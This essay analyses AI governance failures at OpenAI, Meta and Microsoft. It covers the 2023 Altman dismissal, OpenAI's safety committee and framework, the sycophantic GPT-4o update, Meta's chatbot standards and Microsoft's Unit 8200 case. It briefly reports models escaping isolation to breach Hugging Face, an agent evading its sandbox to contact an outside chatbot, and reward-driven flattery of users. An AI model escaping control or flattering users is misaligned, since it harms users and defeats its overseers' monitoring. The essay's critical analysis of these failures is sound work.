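- three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

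Four votes were therefore enough to remove Altman. Sutskever later testified that he had considered removing him for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman.

McCauley testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

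### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three independent directors removed Altman as chief executive and director, and Brockman as chairman. They told Altman on a video call minutes beforehand. The public statement said, without giving examples, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman, whom the board had expected to stay on as president, resigned within hours.

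Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI, but Sutskever recalled that practical obstacles quickly ended the talks. On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. The board instead appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch.

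On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research unit. OpenAI's staff began signing a letter to the directors, calling them "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". The signatories said they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the whole board resigned and Altman returned. About 500 people had signed when City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns* appeared. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

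Sutskever signed too. "I never intended to harm OpenAI," he wrote in a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). That left three directors holding out, and late on Tuesday they reached a deal. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman of a new board that also included the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat.

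### What the directors had not been told

Examples of the lack of candour became public six months later, in May 2024, when Toner told a podcast that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and in some cases lied outright. She said the board had no warning of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund, and had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, according to another Fortune report (2024).

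More evidence emerged in spring 2026 at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Shivon Zilis, a director until early 2023, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of notice before ChatGPT's release, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Zilis was not a neutral witness, since she has children with Musk and his lawyers called her. But Toner, who had no such tie, described the same thing, so the ChatGPT complaint is the best supported of the allegations.

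Two others concern the deployment safety board, a joint body through which OpenAI and Microsoft reviewed models before release. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had reviewed it. She did not think the model was very dangerous but, according to AIChief, wanted strong precedents set before the technology became more powerful. The former directors complain that Altman had not told them about the release. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts the release among the red flags that led to his dismissal.

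The other allegation concerns a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, and that this was false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). She had checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, whose account did not match Altman's (Shopifreaks, 2026, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*). It is unclear whether the model skipped the review. TokenFeed writes that Murati made sure the model was reviewed, while Musk's lawyer contended that Altman released it without review.

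Sutskever had included the GPT-4 Turbo episode in a 52-page memo that the independent directors had asked him to write. In it he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", a charge he confirmed at the trial, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). But most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. Under questioning in 2025, he said that he had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. It had not occurred to him to talk to several other people named in the memo. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors had their own reasons to distrust Altman besides the memo, but they dismissed him without checking much of its contents.

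The jury decided in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Altman misled the board.

### What the law firm found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the investigation that Altman had accepted. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the investigation had found that the old board acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The company attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and said that concerns about product safety had not caused it. Altman rejoined the board.

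This partly fits the directors' account, since Toner also denied that a frightening technical advance had prompted the vote and said that the problem was Altman's honesty. A board may dismiss a chief executive it doesn't trust even if his conduct doesn't require it to. But if, as Toner says, some of Altman's misstatements were about safety processes, OpenAI's distinction between trust and safety doesn't fully hold. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's lawyers, was asked to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. He said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

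OpenAI did not publish a written report of the investigation, so outsiders cannot tell how WilmerHale weighed the ChatGPT launch or the release in India.

### Why the board lost

Nobody legally overrode the directors. They could have refused to resign, but would have been left governing a company with almost no staff.

During the crisis, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. She had a point in principle, because the directors' duty was to humanity and not to the company's survival. But Microsoft had offered the staff jobs, and if they had accepted, the same people would have built much the same technology at a company with no nonprofit board above it.

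Money probably mattered as well. Employees held equity, and the dismissal had put at risk a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The independent directors held no equity, which protected them from this temptation, but it also meant that staff could lose a lot of money from a decision in which the directors had no financial stake. It is impossible to say how many people signed for this reason. Some were loyal to Altman or angry at how the board had treated him, and Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own equity. By 2026 he estimated his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

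OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power. Nadella described his company's position as "below them, above them, around them". Zilis recalled the remark in court as terrifying. Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal and received little notice of it, but within three days it could offer him and his staff jobs.

The board handled the public explanation badly because it made a serious accusation without giving examples that would let outsiders judge it. Meanwhile, McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were telling employees by phone that there had been "an evil coup". Even Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, wanted Altman back. She testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent.

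The directors had some reason for secrecy. Sutskever kept his memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear", and he sent it as a disappearing email in case it leaked. But the secrecy left the directors with no senior executive prepared to defend the decision and no agreement with Microsoft. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

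A detailed explanation on the first day might have kept some employees from signing the letter. It would have helped the board more than additional legal power, since the board already had all the legal power it needed. It is much less certain that an explanation would have been enough to counter Microsoft's offer and the threat to the planned share sale.

### The Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May 2024, the day Toner's podcast interview came out, OpenAI announced a board Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Its members were Taylor, D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman, so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own company's safety work. The committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024), which is an input right.

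That September, Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The board also gave the SSC authority to oversee safety practices and to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns. In effect, the committee can veto launches, although staff and executives still run the ordinary launch reviews.

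By then OpenAI was planning to change its structure. The 2023 dispute had set off this effort, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, and it drew objections from the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. In October 2025 they accepted a different plan that kept the nonprofit in control and turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which pursues a stated public purpose alongside profit.

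Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the terms on safety:

- The nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
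- The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The SSC's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- OpenAI must give the attorney general of California advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority.

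The California agreement also requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute about it. These rules are much harder to change quietly than Google's weapons pledge, which executives deleted from a web page. But although OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before changing the company's mission or who controls it, the agreement sets no minimum notice period for changing the SSC's powers.

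Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed the authority the SSC already had, according to Fortune (2025). Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, welcomed the rule that directors must consider only the mission on safety issues. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Weissman, another critic, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to impose them, and its failure supports his point.

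The SSC's power should at least be easier to use. Delaying a model by a few weeks is a far smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, and employees are less likely to threaten to resign over it. But the committee still relies on the company for information, as the old board did. The chair's right to see what the company's directors see would not by itself have revealed the launch of ChatGPT, because the board had not been told about it either.

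The SSC's independence is also incomplete. In November 2025 it had four members, and all but its chair, Kolter, also sat on the company's board. One of them was Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, added Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Delaware had required the Foundation to have at least two directors who have no vote on the company's board, including the SSC's chair, within a year of the restructuring.

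Christiano is unusually blunt for a member of such a committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". But the agreements with the two states do not require the SSC to publish its decisions, so outsiders may never learn whether it has stopped a release or allowed one despite objections.

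## Two approvals that let a problem through: OpenAI's GPT-4o update and Meta's chatbot rules, 2025

The former directors said OpenAI's board failed in 2023 partly because Altman had withheld information from it. In two cases from 2025, reviewers had the relevant information and the product went ahead anyway. OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, although some of its testers thought something seemed off. Meta approved written rules that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

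OpenAI already had a published safety framework when it released the update, but the framework did not apply to this kind of harm.

### What OpenAI's framework covers

OpenAI wrote most of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, still seems to be in force. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

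Each has two thresholds. A model is *High* if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by meaningfully helping people with only basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It is *Critical* if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

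The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews the evidence. Staff first test a model and send the group a report on its capabilities. The group then either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies by outsiders. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how the harm could come about, which safeguards would prevent it and how well they work. The SAG can then recommend release or stronger safeguards, or ask for more evidence.

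### Who decides on a release

The SAG has an input right on releases, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. Another clause allows the leadership to decide without the SAG's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". This clause is presumably meant to stop the SAG from blocking a launch by delaying its advice, but read literally, it also lets the chief executive skip the group altogether.

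This makes the promise about High models weaker than it looks. Deciding whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk takes judgement, and the person who makes the final decision is also responsible for launch dates and revenue.

Nobody below the board has a veto. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release under OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California, can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But someone has to alert the committee to a disagreement worth reviewing. Employees can help, since they may request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation. They can also report suspected violations under a separate policy on raising concerns, although the framework sets no deadline for answering these reports. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it does not specifically promise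 to disclose when the leadership has overruled the SAG.

The leadership can change the framework much as it approves a launch. The SAG reviews the proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the leadership decides. The framework requires no public notice beforehand.

### When a competitor releases a dangerous model first

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to loosen its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that loosening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

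A decent argument for such a clause is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from another company's model. A company that has planned for this may also be less tempted to quietly ignore its own rules. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions. The condition about overall risk also gets easier to meet as other companies behave worse, because one more poorly protected model then adds less to the danger. The only fixed minimum is the standard of a competitor that OpenAI itself considers careless.

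The duty to acknowledge the change is the most useful part, because outsiders could see the change and object. However, competitors' models can also affect a decision without any announcement. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". If it gave this a lot of weight, it could accept weaker safeguards without OpenAI invoking the clause.

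### Changes since April 2025

In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion to its Preparedness Framework, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The new document sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who approves a release. If OpenAI makes material changes to the new document, it must present them to the Safety and Security Committee and publish them, with reasons, within 30 days after making them.

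A larger revision followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment during an internal test of hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. Separately, early tests suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

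OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold and began preparing another version of the framework, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. In version 2, the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it did not do so in time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical on 1 September, and on 28 September the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Still, the threshold seems to have had some effect, because pausing training is expensive and OpenAI did it before it was sure of the rating.

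It has also become less clear who prepares the SAG's evidence. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied this. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

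The SAG can settle a few questions itself, such as whether the framework applies to a model when this is unclear. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident, and if people disagree, the SAG decides, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the procedures OpenAI published in November 2026.

### The update that flattered users

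None of this helped with the update to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI had used in ChatGPT since May 2024. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025, nine days after it published version 2 of the framework. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as OpenAI acknowledged a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

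The problem arose in training, where OpenAI scores a model's answers using several *reward signals* and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. The update combined a number of changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

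OpenAI checked the update before releasing it. Automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation generally produced good results. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI described only these safety tests as able to block a launch. In an *A/B test*, which compares two versions by giving them to different users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it.

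Experienced model designers also spent time talking to the new version, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test that measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

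OpenAI had to weigh good numbers against a few people's unease about the update. It launched "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", a decision it later called "the wrong call". In its review, the company uses "we" throughout and never names the person or group that made the decision.

The A/B test results were also weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI's tests measure things like thumbs-up ratings and which answers people prefer, and the update had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on these tests. The expert testers were the only check likely to notice when an answer people liked was not a good one, but they could only give input, not make the decision.

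### The rollback and the new launch rules

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI acted quickly, but *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million at the time, so many people could have asked a flattering model for personal advice in even a few days.

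OpenAI then changed its launch rules:

- Someone must explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch.
- Problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality can now block a launch. OpenAI committed to blocking on the basis of testers' impressions or indirect measurements, even when A/B tests look good.
- OpenAI will add tests for sycophancy, and may let volunteers try some updates before launch.
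- It will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

The commitment to block a launch on testers' impressions matters most because it addresses the mistake OpenAI had just made. But OpenAI did not say whose impressions count or how many testers have to be worried, and it did not give testers a veto. Someone still has to weigh their doubts against good metrics, as in April, but that person can now cite a written rule.

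In OpenAI's defence, vague unease is a poor reason to cancel a launch. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it did not report in its review how often testers had doubted updates that turned out fine. If they had doubted most of those, ignoring their doubts once more was a smaller error than it looks in hindsight. A less drastic rule would have been to let a tester's doubt delay the launch by a few days while someone looked for its cause. A few days might well have been enough, since OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the release.

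OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind for a different risk. eWeek reports that under the monitoring system OpenAI announced in August 2026, a process flagged by a security alert stops unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In April 2025, by contrast, the default was to launch the GPT-4o update unless someone could show what was wrong with it.

It isn't clear how consistently OpenAI follows the new rule. On 20 September an AI agent in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞. That seems to conflict with a 30-minute limit, unless the limit did not yet apply to that system. OpenAI then suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable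 models until 1 October.

### Why the framework did not apply

The Preparedness Framework would not have stopped the GPT-4o update even if everyone had followed it perfectly. It covers an incremental update only if the update brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and this one changed the model's manner rather than its capabilities. Flattery also fell outside OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A sycophantic chatbot may do a little damage to each of many people, but the framework is for disasters that are immediate or beyond repair.

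Version 2 had also dropped persuasion from the list of tracked risks, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies and continue to study its models' effects on emotional well-being. Keeping the category probably wouldn't have made much difference, because GPT-4o had not become noticeably better at changing people's minds. If anything, it agreed with them too readily. The 2026 companion document lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk, but its examples are influence operations and election interference, and OpenAI describes its approach as "exploratory".

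A high threshold for severe harm is defensible, because a committee that reviews everything may have little time for biological weapons. But it means that the most carefully designed part of OpenAI's process covers few of its launches. The rest go through a less formal process, and OpenAI admitted that its review of general model behaviour had been "less robust and formalized".

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

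Meta's problem was in its rules. On 14 August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined which answers were acceptable from Meta AI, the company's assistant, and from the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and it guided the people who built and trained these products. The standards marked the outer limit of what Meta would tolerate, since an "acceptable" answer was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*.

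One section, on users who describe themselves as children, allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", quoted in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Salon (2025) gives a sample answer that Meta had marked acceptable, in which a chatbot praises an eight-year-old's body and calls the child "a treasure I cherish deeply". The standards also let chatbots give false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

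Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards containing these passages, according to Horwitz, the Reuters reporter who obtained them. On paper, this was a broader review than OpenAI gave the GPT-4o update, and it included someone whose job was to consider whether something was right as well as legal.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them earlier in August. A spokesperson called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and the company said those policies prohibit content that sexualises children. PC Gamer noted that Meta did not comment on the passage about race.

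If Meta's account is right, its detailed instructions contradicted a firm higher-level prohibition. The instructions probably mattered more, because someone rating a chatbot's answer will look for the example that resembles it most closely. Meta called the passages "erroneous", but that doesn't explain why several departments approved them. They may have read the passages and found them tolerable, or approved 200 pages without reading all of them closely. Each department may also have checked only its own concerns and assumed that another was checking for risks to children.

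In *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (Reuters, 2025), Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, said she was puzzled that Meta would allow some of this material. She said that letting a user post troubling content is different from producing it. Meta's years of deciding what its users could post may partly explain why it allowed the material. Reviewers used to deciding whether a post must come down will tolerate more than reviewers deciding whether the company should say something to a child.

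The two companies would have needed different remedies. At OpenAI, some people had noticed that something was wrong, and a right to delay the launch would have given their warning some force. At Meta, every department on the list had approved the standards, so giving each a veto would have helped only if one had been willing to use it. The list doesn't show who wrote the passages, who had the final say, or whether any department objected at first and signed after losing the argument.

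Meta was more likely to benefit from a reader who had not written or approved the standards. Internal audit could have compared the examples with the company's own ban on sexualising children, and publishing the standards would have let parents and journalists do the same. Senator Markey had already shown interest, writing to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about AI chatbots in September 2023. Meta removed the passages on children within two weeks of the Reuters reporter's questions, shortly before the article appeared, though Markey later complained that it had not revised the rules until Reuters made them public. The company could evidently recognise the problem and fix it quickly once someone outside had asked.

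## Microsoft's review of sensitive uses and its Israeli military customer, 2025

Reporters also exposed the problem at Microsoft, but there the rule was sound and a customer seems to have been breaking it. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Seven weeks later Microsoft shut off some of the services involved.

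The company already had a detailed escalation path for risky uses of AI. Its public accounts of the dispute don't mention anyone using it.

### How an employee reports a sensitive use

Microsoft calls an AI project a *sensitive use* if someone could foreseeably use or misuse the system in one of three ways, which Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists:

- to affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, such as access to healthcare;
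- to cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- to restrict people's human rights, for example with camera systems in public spaces that could limit the right to assemble.

Because the criteria include misuse, an employee should report a project even if the customer's stated purpose is harmless. Microsoft trains its salespeople to recognise these cases as well as its engineers, which is sensible, since a salesperson often hears first what a customer wants. According to Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a report then goes through up to four stages:

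1. The employee submits the case through a central tool, which sends it to a local "Responsible AI Champ", a colleague who knows the company's AI rules.
2. The Champ gathers the facts with the project team and the Office of Responsible AI, the central office for these rules, and checks whether earlier cases already provide an answer.
3. If they don't, or if the case needs more expertise, a working group of specialists discusses it and recommends what to do.
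4. The hardest cases go to a committee called Aether, which advises Microsoft's senior leadership team. The senior leaders decide cases that are both new and high-impact.

Some of these names are probably out of date. Aether set up the reviews, but Microsoft later moved them to the Office of Responsible AI under Natasha Crampton, according to Eric Horvitz's website. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a Sensitive Uses Panel of staff from research, policy and engineering that now advises on difficult cases. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead a council of senior executives that meets quarterly to oversee the whole programme.

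A review usually ends with extra requirements. For example, when Microsoft built a tool that drafts summaries of radiology reports, the reviewers' requirements led the team to leave the tool off by default and to make a radiologist approve each draft before it entered a patient's record. Reviewers can also narrow a project or advise the team to drop it.

The office had handled more than 1,900 cases between 2019 and June 2026, over 450 of them in the last twelve months. Nearly 30% of those recent cases involved systems built for a particular customer. Microsoft breaks the cases down by technology and industry but not by outcome, so its figures, like Google's, don't show how often a review stopped anything.

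Microsoft describes one refusal in detail. A law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee reported all three uses, and the specialists ruled on each separately. They refused the use at traffic stops because the technology was not mature enough to prevent serious harm when it made mistakes. They allowed a trial system inside prisons, provided that humans kept control and the agency trained its staff and consulted Microsoft before using the system for anything else. The agency accepted the explanation and dropped the traffic-stop idea, so Microsoft did not have to maintain its refusal against a customer who insisted.

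This process covers AI systems and mostly takes place before a release or a sale. A military unit that rents storage may not trigger it, even if what the unit stores would plainly meet the third criterion. A customer can also change how it uses a service years after signing the contract.

### The first review and the protests

Microsoft supplied Israel's defence ministry with software, cloud storage and AI services such as translation. After news outlets reported that these sales had risen sharply during the war in Gaza, employees and activists, including a group called No Azure for Apartheid, accused the company of enabling human rights abuses.

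On 15 May 2025 Microsoft (2025) published the result of a review by its own staff and an outside firm it did not name. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. The company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds. eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?* (2025) reported that critics were unconvinced.

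Days later a Microsoft engineer interrupted a speech by the chief executive, Satya Nadella, shouting that Azure powered Israeli war crimes, and Microsoft dismissed him. On 1 July, 59 shareholders holding more than $80 million in shares filed a proposal asking Microsoft to report on how well its human rights checks worked, according to *Risky Business* (2025), a briefing for investors. The protests grew after the August revelations. Late that month protesters occupied Smith's office, and Reuters reported that Microsoft had dismissed four employees over demonstrations on its premises. The company cited serious breaches of its policies and safety concerns.

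A company can reasonably dismiss people for occupying an executive's office, even if they are right about the contract. But Microsoft had already had to reopen the question that its May review was supposed to settle.

### A million calls an hour

The Guardian published its investigation with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call on 6 August. The customer was Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency. The unit had once kept the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, it now kept recordings of millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank in a separate, customised area of Azure, and aimed to store "a million calls an hour".

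Leaked Microsoft documents suggested that by July the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio, on the company's servers in the Netherlands. Some of the data may have belonged to other units. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the system had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks.

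How much Microsoft knew is disputed. Nadella met the unit's commander in late 2021 and, according to the leaked documents, called the partnership "critical". The company expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended the meeting for ten minutes, that its work with the unit was about cybersecurity, and that it had never been aware of the unit using its services to surveil civilians. But one intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files.

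Both accounts could be true. Managers in Israel may have guessed what the recordings were without telling headquarters, particularly if the customer was valuable and nobody had asked them.

### The second review

On 15 August Microsoft announced that it had hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate the Guardian's allegations with help from technical consultants. It also said that its standard terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. When Microsoft summarised those terms in May, it mentioned bans on uses that inflict harm or affect people in ways the law forbids, but did not mention mass surveillance.

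Brad Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees on 25 September that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the defence ministry. He based the decision on Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance, which he said the company had applied in every country for more than two decades. Under a second principle, Microsoft does not open customers' content in this kind of inquiry, so the investigators never examined the recordings. They used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, which contained evidence supporting "elements of" the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

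This evidence showed how much the ministry was using, but not what it had stored. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. That seems a fair way to enforce a rule when the company won't look at the customer's data. The company can act on strong indirect evidence and leave the customer, who knows what is in the files, to rebut it.

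The decision probably did little to reduce the surveillance. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that it would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military, in a report carried by SecurityWeek. Microsoft would not say how it would stop the military from moving the work to one of the hundreds of other Azure subscriptions the military held. Microsoft also couldn't stop its competitors from serving the unit. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), the Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud.

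### Could Microsoft have found this itself?

In Microsoft's favour, it enforced its rule against a government at war within two months of a specific allegation and without conclusive proof. Its promise not to open customers' files also has a legitimate purpose. Hospitals and banks store their records on Azure, and they would have good reason to leave if Microsoft searched a customer's data whenever a newspaper accused that customer of wrongdoing.

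Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting and said that some of the newspaper's sources were outside Microsoft and had information the company could not get because of its privacy commitments. Those commitments explain why Microsoft couldn't listen to the calls, but not why it failed to act earlier on its own records, which were the basis of the second review. The journalists had also worked partly from internal Microsoft documents and had spoken to people at the company. The blind spots that Microsoft listed in May don't account for the failure either, because the recordings were in Azure and not on the military's own servers or another company's cloud.

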